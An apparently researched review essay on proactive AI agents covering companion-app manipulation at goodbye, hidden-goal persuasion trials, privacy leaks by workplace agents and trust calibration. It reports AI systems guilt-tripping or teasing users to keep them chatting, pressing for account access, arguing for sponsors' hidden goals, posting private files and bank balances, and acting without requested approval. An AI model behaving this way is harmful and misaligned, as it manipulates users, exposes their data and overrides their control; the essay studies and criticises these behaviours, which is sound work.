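Ordinary product testing could have the same effect without any further training. Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent's morning message and keeps the one that more people answer. One lists the day's appointments, and the other ends with "and there's something in your inbox you'll want to see". The second gets more replies because it withholds information, so the company keeps it. After twenty rounds of testing, the agent might tease, flatter and hint at trouble every morning, although everyone involved believed they were making the messages more relevant.

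A sales goal can be harder for users to detect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built a chatbot to help people choose an e-book. One version only displayed sponsored books first. In another, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose them. The two versions had identical interfaces, so shoppers could not tell from the interface which one they were using.

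An agent may also gain from being allowed to do more. Kenton and colleagues worried that a language model might talk a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet. In everyday use, an agent whose makers reward it for finishing tasks might tell its user, "I could have saved you that late fee if you'd let me make payments." This may be true and worth knowing. But if the agent says it after every small mishap and never mentions the risks of giving it access to a bank account, it is pressuring the user to hand over control.

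### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The most detailed evidence of manipulation in commercial products concerns chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these chatbots respond when users say goodbye. A farewell signals to the software that the user is about to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

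The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. A language model wrote the user's side for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the chatbot's response. On five of the apps, 37.4% of responses were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative responses, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

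The five apps all sold premium extras at the time, and three of them also carried adverts. Flourish did neither. This fits the theory that commercial incentives encourage manipulation, but one exception is weak evidence. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the responses resulted from training, developers' instructions or something else. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a character's clingy response may partly result from how its creator wrote it.

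The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a stock farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative responses from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

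| Response to the goodbye | Share of manipulative responses in the audit | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
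| Hints at something still to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by "up to 14×", but this figure is large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. The most effective response added about 82 seconds.

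Curiosity and anger helped explain why people sent extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative response. About 75% of these participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, which gave the software another chance to keep them talking. One participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" even after Jessie had pretended to grab them by the arm.

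The hint was the most effective tactic, and people who received it were no less loyal to the app than people who received the neutral goodbye. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the company. The possessive responses, by contrast, made people much more likely to say they would leave. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations might therefore remove the possessive lines and keep the hint.

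In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It evidently works with very little relationship, but neither period is long enough to show what months of familiarity would add.

Participants had already agreed to chat with Jessie, and the simulated users in the audit had started their own conversations. The software took the initiative only when it tried to reopen a conversation that the other person had ended. Such an attempt is more like an unprompted message than an ordinary answer is, but the findings don't show how people would respond to a companion that texted them the next morning.

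### Assistants with hidden goals

An ordinary assistant has less reason to plead with its users, but its makers could give it a goal that users don't know about. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed decisions with an AI agent. Agents with hidden goals shifted people's preferences towards harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Also giving the agents established manipulation techniques did not increase the harm.

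Akbulut and colleagues ran nine larger experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement before and after learning more about it. They could then act on that view, for example by giving up part of their payment to try the supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

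The researchers counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in the conversations about public policy. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The second figure matters more for ordinary products, since a developer is far more likely to give an agent a sales target than to tell it to use these tactics.

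More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing views or persuading people to commit money. On health, the manipulative version reversed more views than the other version, which was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's views, but this was only a correlation.

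The results varied by country as well as by topic. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its agent only on Americans may therefore learn little about how it will affect people elsewhere.

These experiments also don't measure the effect of manipulation alone. Some of the model's advantage over the card was probably ordinary persuasion, because the model could answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

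Even so, both sets of results suggest that developers should worry more about an agent's goal than about particular phrases. A filter that removed every appeal to guilt might leave most of the influence in place. It would not stop an agent from choosing its moment well and describing only the option its maker preferred.

Hidden goals could affect everyday advice too. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave an assistant an undisclosed incentive in such conversations and told participants about it only at the end. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites evidence that hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs in these conversations, at least briefly, and tests an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tests a similar defence, a companion that warns users when it detects a dark pattern. These warnings are also unprompted, so they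 can interrupt people at bad moments and raise false alarms.

None of these experiments tested what happens when an agent makes the first contact, because the researchers arranged the conversations. The closest evidence is the 2022 diary study, in which people recorded guilt-tripping notifications from scripted apps. It showed that the messages annoyed people, but it did not show whether they worked. A proper test would have an agent contact some people first, let others start the conversation, and follow both groups for several weeks.

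### Support that people want

Many people want an agent to influence them. Someone learning Portuguese or trying to save money may be grateful for a push at the right moment. The agent needs the same timing, memory and persistence to give that push as it would to manipulate them.

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medication. Another reminder helps if the person forgot. It doesn't help if they are confused or having side effects, and it becomes pressure if they have deliberately refused. The agent can't tell from the missed dose alone which of these happened, so it should find out before reminding them again. It could write, "I have no record of your nine o'clock tablets. Would you like another reminder, or are you leaving them today?"

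Alberts reviewed 15 papers on technologies that help people change their habits and collected 50 design suggestions. The papers all drew on self-determination theory, which treats guilt as a controlling form of motivation even though people feel it internally. Alberts cites a meta-analysis in which increases in more self-directed motivation, where people act for their own reasons, were associated with healthier behaviour, both at the end of a programme and later.

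Several of the designs let people choose their own goals, such as a weekly number of steps, or change them over time. One paper suggested that users set their own reminders, which also gives them control over the timing. Choice is harder to offer when people need expert help, because a physiotherapy patient, for example, may not know which exercises are safe. One suggestion was to give such patients games with an "illusion of autonomy", in which the outcomes were already set. This seems unnecessarily deceptive, since a therapist can say which exercises are fixed and let the patient choose the order or the time of day.

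People also need to know why a change is worth making. Only two of the 15 papers proposed explaining the value of a task or goal to the user. Giving reasons matters even more when an agent speaks first, because the user may have forgotten what they asked for. It also makes it easier for the user to notice when the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal.

Suppose a user has asked an agent to help them save £200 this month for a new boiler, and they are about to buy a concert ticket. The agent could write, "You wanted to keep £200 for the boiler. This ticket would leave £140. Do you still want it?" This reminds the user of a goal they chose and gives them a reason they can check. If the user says yes, the agent should buy the ticket and say no more about it. If the agent instead wrote, "Future you is going to be so disappointed", it would be using the same knowledge to make the user think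 about their own weakness, without giving them a reason to consider.

Refusing should be easy. The user should have to say no only once, and the agent shouldn't act hurt. The people who had to tell Jessie twice that they were leaving could not refuse this easily. The agent should also take a refusal into account in later messages. If the user buys the ticket and the agent mentions it every day until the boiler arrives, refusing has only prolonged the argument.

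Some people want more than gentle encouragement. In one study in the review, participants over 55 found warnings about their lack of progress motivating, unlike younger people in earlier research. An agent should therefore ask each user how hard to push.

A harder case is someone who says on Monday, "Don't let me order cigarettes, whatever I tell you", and tries to order some on Friday night. The agent can fairly remind them once of Monday's request. If they insist, it should usually give way, because it cannot know whether they are having a weak moment or have changed their mind. A person who wants to bind themselves could agree in advance to a fixed delay, so that the agent need not apply emotional pressure.

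Alberts's main criticism of these technologies is that they try to keep people using the product. In ten of the 15 papers, the main aim was to make the technology or its tasks enjoyable, rather than to help people value the new habit for their own reasons. Only one paper explicitly discussed maintaining the habit without the technology. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour, such as waving an arm to raise a step tracker's count. A company would record someone who stops using its fitness app as a lost customer, even though that person may have joined a gym.

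The review can't establish which designs work best, because only three of the studies lasted longer than a month and none of those had a control group. But it argues that people should eventually stop needing the support, which is a good test of whose interests an agent serves. Ding and colleagues likewise reject engagement and dependence as measures of success. A developer could instead check whether people still meet their goals three months after it turns the reminders off, although a company that charges by the month has little incentive to run that check.

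## Intrusion into shared workspaces and private information

An AI agent can harm people, even without a hidden goal, by showing the wrong audience something it had permission to read. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google employee who was making a poster and kept the draft in the team's folder. When a colleague asked about it in the team chat, the employee said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. An AI agent in the chat then posted a link to the draft. The employee's reaction was "No, no, no. It's not ready."

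The agent had access to the file, and the colleagues probably did too, since it was in their folder. A check of file permissions would have found nothing wrong. Contextual integrity explains why the employee was upset anyway. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flow using five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on.

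Most of these were acceptable in the poster's case, because the same colleagues would have seen the same poster once it was finished. But access to a file does not include permission to show it to others. The person who makes a draft normally decides when to show it, and the agent took that decision away from them.

The theory depends on what counts as a setting. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) argues that it should mean a social domain rather than a technical platform or a company's business practice. A team may use one chat service to discuss a job candidate, report a bug and tease someone about their lunch, and the norms for repeating each of these are different. Treating the whole service as one setting would be convenient for an agent's developers, but it would ignore these differences.

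### When an agent can read more than it should repeat

Until recently, many files that employees had permission to open stayed private because finding them took effort. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years let many employees view far more than anyone intended. Michael Bargury, whose company sells software for policing agents, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious humans, and that agents don't get tired. He also said his company had seen many real cases of agents revealing material to employees who should not have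 had it.

A proactive agent adds a second danger because it may choose where to send what it finds. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an agent posted a man's personal bank balances in his company's Slack. The man was Shane Mac, a chief executive. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the agent as Grok Bot. According to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), Mac had told the agent to send a monthly report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, it posted the report in a company channel called "Exec-team". The head of product messaged Mac, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance.

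Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, but his agents shared their connections. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the shared cloud computer as an advantage because jobs can continue when the user steps away. Mac had also taken the common precaution of giving the agent read-only access to his accounts. OpenAI's dots have a similar limit when they look for ways to help. Read-only access prevents an agent from moving money, but the agent can still tell people how much there is.

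Tests suggest that agents often share too much even when they message the right person. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps. For each task, some items had to go into the message and others had to stay out. Twelve agents leaked something in more than half the tasks. In one longer trial, a user asked for a quick message telling Nora what remained on their to-do list. The agent sent Nora all 12 items, including errands involving the vet and the plumber.

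Goel and Gurevych searched for situations in which other models had leaked, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing agents. Among those that completed more than three-quarters of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the tasks it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, so a company that chose an agent for its ability to finish work would learn little about how likely it is to leak.

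Agents can leak less private information if they consider the recipient before writing a message. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to write down who would receive the message, and what was appropriate for that person, before composing it. Leaks fell from 52% to 16% of attempted tasks on average, and the agents became better at including what the recipient needed. A filter that removed sensitive details from finished messages also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that most messages no longer served their purpose.

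In simulated office work, a similar instruction was less effective. Fu and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 with 125 cases, and the share in which the model disclosed something sensitive fell only from 28% to 22%. The model also passed on less of the information the recipient needed, 85% instead of 93%. The simulated documents could mix sensitive and useful details in the same meeting transcript, which may explain why the instruction helped less. Users can also increase disclosure without meaning to. The rate nearly doubled when the user's instructions listed relevant sources without filtering out the sensitive ones.

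Both tests began with a request, which gave the agent a purpose and a recipient. An agent that volunteers something in a group chat is given neither. It addresses everyone in the chat and has to guess what they are all entitled to know. People often disagree about this, as *Say Something Else* (2026) points out, so developers cannot settle it with a fixed list of sensitive topics. One participant in the Google study said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share broadly.

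### Google's Team Agent

The agent that posted the poster, which Qadri and colleagues call Team Agent, is the subject of the fullest study so far of a proactive agent in real teams. More than 20 teams at the company used it over five months, including researchers, product teams and technical support staff. The agent wrote about a quarter of the more than 41,000 conversational turns.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, documents and code much as it would a new colleague. People could summon it by tagging it, but it could also act unprompted. It could file a bug report after reading about a problem in the chat, schedule a meeting it inferred people needed, turn a brainstorm into a project document, or warn a team that a software design had drifted from earlier decisions. It also tried to improve how people talked to each other by suggesting that they move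 a derailing conversation elsewhere or sending someone private feedback. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable.

Every team member signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined. An administrator chose which folders it could open by default, and members could adjust access to their own files. Teams could list the people the agent was allowed to message privately. Tagging a message, document or bug with #NoAgent kept the agent from reading it. The agent could not use its private conversations when it spoke in the group, and a team could remove the agent from a chat at any time.

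In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less.

The researchers chose people with a range of jobs and both good and bad opinions of the agent. This was a sensible way to discover what could happen, but the number of people who mentioned a problem does not show how common it was. The researchers relied on what participants remembered and felt, and did not check their accounts against the chat logs. All the participants worked for one technology company, where people may be unusually willing to experiment with AI.

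Some of the people who wrote the paper had also built the agent. The interviewers had no part in its design and kept the raw interviews from the developers, which probably made participants more candid. They worked for the same company as the developers, but the paper's many embarrassing findings suggest that this did not stop them from reporting problems. An outside team might still have asked different questions.

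### How its help went wrong

Team Agent often missed what colleagues understood without writing it down. For example, people on a team usually know which documents are out of date, but the agent treated every file as equally current and quoted old notes in discussions, "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions and left comments asking people to correct them. One team arrived in the morning to a pile of notifications about these false errors, which took many developers away from their work. When the agent wrote up informal brainstorms, one participant's team ended up with "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read".

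The agent also got people's roles wrong. In one team, it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president was part of the organisation the bugs belonged to, but nobody on the team would have expected an executive to help fix them. The agent had treated someone senior to the project as someone working on it. Tagging takes almost no effort, and people rely on each other's sense of embarrassment to keep it rare. An agent has no such restraint unless its developers build one in.

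After someone made a sarcastic joke in a team chat, the agent sent a message objecting to its "language" and "mood". The participant who described this was "freaked" out. The message was private, but the correction was mistaken and showed that the agent had been assessing how people spoke. Some participants thought an agent should never give this sort of feedback, even accurately, because it was a manager's job.

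The agent also mistook lively discussion for conflict. When people offered different points of view, it summarised the two sides and asked whether they would like to meet. "No, we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat," one participant remembered thinking. Another pointed out that somebody now had to turn down a meeting that neither colleague had wanted. The ProACT system avoids this mistake in principle, because Yang and colleagues count disagreement as a breakdown only when it blocks the work, for example by hiding a trade-off. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a disagreement is blocking the work.

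The least obvious failure was that colleagues stopped helping each other. One participant used to get replies from colleagues after posting a problem in the team chat. Then the agent began to respond first. Its response was no help, but the participant said "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". The participant called this a "bystander effect", after the psychological finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. Emoji reactions can cause the same confusion. Colleagues use them to show that they have seen a message or dealt with it, so everyone may move on after a stray thumbs-up from an agent.

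In this case the person who needed help suffered most, and the harm came from other people not replying. Nobody could have seen that harm by reading the agent's reply. The agent might do better to wait until colleagues have had time to answer, or to say plainly that the question is still open. Qadri and colleagues recommend visible markers for anything an agent does unprompted in a chat and a simple way to undo its changes to documents.

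Stricter barriers stopped the agent from carrying information from private conversations into the group, so it could not leak confidences, but it also could not use them tactfully. One participant contrasted it with a good programme manager, who hears something privately and then runs a meeting better without mentioning it. Teams that used one agent in several chats worried instead that its shared memory might carry something from a chat of 20 people into one of 1,500.

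### Feeling watched

Several participants felt that the agent was surveilling them. "There is this thing that is observing you," said one, who compared it to Big Brother. Qadri and colleagues point out that Team Agent gathered and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. Unlike those systems, however, it also commented on people's tone, and a rebuke makes it harder for people to forget that their messages are stored.

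The feedback seems to have affected people well beyond those who received it. One participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to keep the agent from complaining. Once people have seen the agent object to a harmless joke, they can't predict what else it will object to, so the safest response is to joke less.

Participants described a chilling effect, meaning that people held back things they would otherwise have said. One had worked to make the team chat a place for very candid conversation and felt that the agent undermined this. Another thought their team might be using the chat less since the agent was added. Some set up private chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive subjects such as hiring or to have a space of their own. The #NoAgent tag could have kept the agent from reading such messages, but writers have to remember it every time and trust that it works.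 Moving to another chat is easier, but it may cut off colleagues who aren't invited.

These are people's impressions, and the researchers did not measure how often or how frankly people wrote. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a separate experiment, offers only loose support. People in all-human teams talked more often and for longer than people in teams with an AI member, but the teams were operating a simulated system together, so the human members may have said less because they had less to say to a machine. To test for chilling, a company could compare teams before and after an agent joins, and vary whether the agent comments on tone.

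People who felt they had never chosen the agent found it hardest to accept. One said it had been "thrust upon us" and added, "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Another could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. Yet everyone had formally opted in, and the agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list. An administrator may have filled in the list without explaining it, or people may have signed the agreement without expecting much to come of it. Refusing freely is also hard when a whole team is adopting an agent, because the person who refuses has to leave the chat or keep everyone else from using it.

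Some people an agent affects have even less say. A visitor to a large channel, or a colleague named in a shared document, may never have seen a consent form. The study interviewed only users of Team Agent, so it does not include these people's views.

### What it did well

The agent also had substantial successes, and one participant called it a "lifesaver". Another participant had sent the team a design document a month earlier, but it had got lost among the chat messages. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, it found that one, and the lead approved it. The agent was responding to a request in this case, and it could answer so well because it had access to a conversation that no busy person would reread.

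One participant said the agent, working unprompted, found an obscure bug "through a path that I think no human would have possibly tried", but complained that it had also cluttered documents with mistaken diagnoses. Both came from the agent's habit of checking everything, including strange bugs that a bored human reviewer would miss and old documents that the reviewer would leave alone.

Two people were carrying on a long exchange in a channel with 1,500 members. The agent suggested that they move to a side thread, and a participant thought it had "acted very nicely". People often avoid suggesting this because telling a colleague to take a conversation elsewhere can seem rude. Another participant was glad when the agent proposed turning a long back-and-forth into a meeting, and appreciated the private message it sent them when their work had drifted from the team's plan.

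The suggestion of a meeting was therefore welcome in one team and irritating in another. The agent could see that people were exchanging many messages, but it could not reliably tell whether they were stuck or enjoying an argument. Counting messages is enough when two people fill a channel of 1,500 people, because the volume itself is the problem. In a small team, the same number of messages may mean that the discussion is going well.

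Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent's high level of initiative caused both its greatest successes and its worst failures. Making it more cautious about everything would have prevented some of the false alarms, but it might also have kept the agent from finding the bug. A better response would be to let the agent look for problems as widely as its permissions allow, but have it first show doubtful findings to one person who can judge them. A mistaken comment would then waste a minute of one engineer's time instead of a whole team's morning. This would not reduce the feeling of being watched, which comes from the searching.

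### Why colleagues reacted so differently

Some of the disagreement was about what the agent was. One team named it, called it "she" and spoke of its "soul". The participant from that team trusted it more because it was sociable. Another participant insisted, "My teammates are humans." A third said a real personal assistant would be professional and would not send emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. The agent's friendliness implied a relationship, which pleased some people and annoyed others.

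When an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it replied privately that it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, and a participant concluded, "It has a feeling." Other people in the study were disturbed when the agent commented on how a human had spoken. Participants also disagreed about whether it should defer to them. Some disliked taking direction from software, while others wanted it to challenge them as a good manager would. One manager thought it might help by pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody junior dared to.

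People were also more forgiving when they felt the agent was their own experiment. One participant's team was already exploring how AI could change its report-writing, and compared the agent to a puppy, which people do not yet trust but enjoy having around. The participant who felt that the agent had been forced on the team judged all of its unprompted behaviour more harshly. The causation could also run the other way, since people who came to dislike the agent may remember its arrival as more of an imposition. The split is sharp partly because the researchers sought out people on both sides.

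Many participants agreed that an agent should gain trust as a junior employee does, by starting with easy tasks and getting more freedom after doing them well. Team Agent, however, had most of its capabilities switched on from the start. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one participant said, adding that people who do not trust an agent's answers will find its unprompted actions "very scary". Another began to ignore the agent after early mistakes and so missed any later improvement.

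Some teams chose to move more slowly. One gave the agent low-stakes work in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its errors before anyone else saw them. Qadri and colleagues recommend building this approach, known as earned autonomy, into agents from the start. An agent gets more freedom to act unprompted as it proves reliable.

One participant identified a weakness in the comparison with a junior employee. People who are excellent at one part of a job are seldom hopeless at another, so colleagues can generalise from what they have seen, but an agent may be superb at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". A hundred well-written bug reports are therefore poor evidence that it can be trusted to comment on somebody's tone, so a team would have to judge each kind of action separately.

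It was also hard to tell whether the agent would remember feedback. One participant described asking it to stop responding so much and being told "Sure", but said, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory." A new colleague who gave the same answer would remember the conversation and would probably be embarrassed to need a second one.

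## How trust changes over repeated contact

Trust in an automated system is a person's expectation that it will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from earlier research on automation. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the given task.

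Kraus and colleagues illustrate too little trust with fire detectors. People who have heard too many false alarms may stop using a detector, which leaves them unprotected in a fire. Someone who distrusts a good agent can similarly lose money by ignoring a correct warning that a payment will bounce. Too much trust does harm because people stop checking. If an agent fills in a tax form wrongly and the user signs it unread, the user pays the penalty. A developer who simply tries to increase trust will therefore harm the users of any agent that doesn't deserve it.

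*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) uses a model in which trust has three components: capability, predictability and integrity. For example, a user may be confident that an agent can book trains but unsure whether it will ask first, or may suspect that it favours the company that pays commission.

### How an agent loses trust

Harm can build up when an agent repeats a mistake that the user has already corrected. Suppose a user tells an agent that their daughter's school is St Mary's, not St Mark's, and a week later the agent puts a parents' evening at St Mark's in the calendar. The first mistake took the user a minute to correct. The second is worse because the user now has to wonder which of their other corrections had no effect. They may start checking every address, or they may stop correcting the agent, which leads to more mistakes.

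One experiment seems to suggest that repeated failures harm trust less than varied ones. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled six puzzles with a robot that failed three times. For some people it failed in the same way each time, for example by freezing for 15 seconds, while for others it froze once, misplaced a piece once and failed to grip a piece once. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same, probably because people can prepare for a fault they know. But nobody had corrected the robot, and when a fault recurs after a correction, the user also learns that correcting the agent doesn't work.

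The experiment does help explain why uneven ability damages trust. An agent may find an obscure billing error on Monday, which gives the user a reason not to check the flight it books on Tuesday. If that flight leaves from the wrong city, the user has a reason to doubt the next billing error the agent finds. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. The user of a general assistant may see only a few examples of each kind of task, which makes the assistant's failures harder to anticipate.

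An agent that forgets what a user has told it can damage their trust even when no task goes wrong. Suppose a user explains in January that they left their last job because a manager harassed them. In April the agent drafts a cheerful birthday message to that manager. The user can easily delete the draft, but they may feel that confiding in the agent was pointless and tell it less in future, which makes similar mistakes more likely. Tests of memory for personal facts can measure whether a model recalls the harassment, but the model also has to recognise that the harassment is relevant to a birthday message.

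An agent that ignores feedback can lose trust even when it does the job correctly. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals to read simulated logs of an agent's week and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. In one log, the user has told the agent always to get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a 15-minute session in a free slot without asking, then reports what it did.

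On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent began to respect them again. When an agent lapsed once and then behaved well, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43, although participants rated its last action as appropriate. In some logs, the agent had the opposite fault and kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. One participant "stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". The participants were judging somebody else's agent and read about its week of activity in a single survey, so the figures may not match how quickly trust falls and recovers in real use.

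When an agent apologises and then repeats the mistake, the apology becomes a second failure, because it implied that the agent had recognised the problem and would act differently. *From Apology to Action* (2026) treats an AI agent's apology as possible "cheap talk" and uses strategic games to compare the agent's stated reasons for apologising with whether it then cooperates. A developer could run a similar check on an assistant by comparing how often mistakes recur with and without an apology. If the rates are the same, users can't use an apology to predict whether the agent will repeat the mistake.

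### How false alarms hide the message that matters

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails a month, of which five need urgent action. It alerts the user to all five, but also to about 2% of the other 995, or about 20 emails. The agent has judged 98% of the emails correctly, yet only five of its 25 alerts matter. If the user comes to open alerts about as often as past alerts have proved useful, the user will open one in five and, on average, see one of the five urgent emails.

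A more cautious agent might miss one urgent email and raise only one false alarm, so four of its five alerts would be about urgent emails. A user who opened 80% of its alerts would see about three urgent emails, even though this agent detected fewer. A developer who measured only detection would choose the wrong agent.

Real users won't follow this rule exactly. Many will read the first line of an alert before deciding whether to open it, and someone who has just missed a payment may open every alert for a month. The general effect is still plausible. A Google employee described something like it, having learned to ignore Team Agent after its early mistakes.

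### How much initiative people trust

Kraus and colleagues compared four degrees of robot initiative in an experiment with 42 people, mostly students. Each participant planned two do-it-yourself projects, a nesting box and a wall candle holder, with help from a humanoid robot. In the condition they called "intervention", the robot made the decision without the participant's approval.

| Degree of initiative | What the robot did | Change in trust |
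|---|---|---|
| None | Waited for a request | Rose between the first and second project |
| Notification | Offered help that the person could ignore | Rose by the end of the first project |
| Suggestion | Proposed an option and asked whether to choose it | Rose by the end of the first project |
| Intervention | Chose an option, gave a reason and moved on | No significant change |

People rated the robot that notified them as more competent and reliable than the one that chose for them. They also rated it as more competent than the robot that waited, although the two scored about the same on the harder project, where asking for help was more clearly worth the effort. *Does It Affect You?* (2022) reports a similar pattern with a robot tutor. Learners' trust grew significantly when the tutor made suggestions, but not when it intervened.

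The ranking is uncertain because only ten or eleven people experienced each degree of initiative in the planning study. The questionnaire before the task asked about autonomous systems in general, so some of the rise in trust may come from the change of question. Notification involved the most conversation, which people may have enjoyed for its own sake. These experiments predate current language models, and the planning robot's explanations came from scripted templates. A modern agent can explain itself and answer objections, which might make its interventions more acceptable.

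In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kraus, Wagner and colleagues later tried to teach an agent how much initiative to take. They first built a model to estimate a user's trust, using data from 308 people who had played an online business game with an AI adviser and rated its trustworthiness at each of 12 decisions. They then trained the agent on simulated users, rewarding it for earning trust as well as for doing the task well. It balanced the two better than agents with fixed strategies.

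This method would be risky to copy in a product. The adviser in the game was an expert system that could look up the best option, so it deserved people's trust. An agent that is often wrong would earn the same reward for sounding sure of itself. Developers would need to reward the agent when users' trust matches its accuracy, which is harder to measure than trust alone.

How much initiative an agent should take also depends on what the user has asked for. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes about approval but did imperfect work and one that did perfect work but ignored those wishes. When the user wanted to approve each action, participants chose the imperfect agent 68.3% of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, they chose the imperfect agent only 15.0% of the time, mostly preferring the one that did better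 work but asked unnecessarily. People seem to forgive an unneeded question more easily than an unapproved action. This is a reason for agents to ask when in doubt, though asking too often will annoy users.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

People's opinion of an agent can differ from their opinion of the team it joins. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks of an undergraduate course. Each week, each team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a chat with Alex Ivy, an AI teammate that decided when to contribute. In nine teams, Alex challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but was instructed not to propose solutions.

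Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But their view of their team's collaboration improved. On questions such as whether members built on each other's ideas, the teams with the supportive agent began below the other teams and ended above them. In a one-session trial, the challenging agent would have scored better on both measures.

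The supportive agent may not have caused this improvement. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the teams may have bonded while coping with an agent they found irritating. Teams that rated the agent as less helpful did tend to improve more (a correlation of 0.64), but 17 teams were too few to separate this from the effect of the agent's role. The study had no teams without an agent, and the collaboration scores measured students' opinions rather than the quality of their work. The researchers also revised both versions of the agent after the first session and left one session out of the main analysis because of a technical fault.

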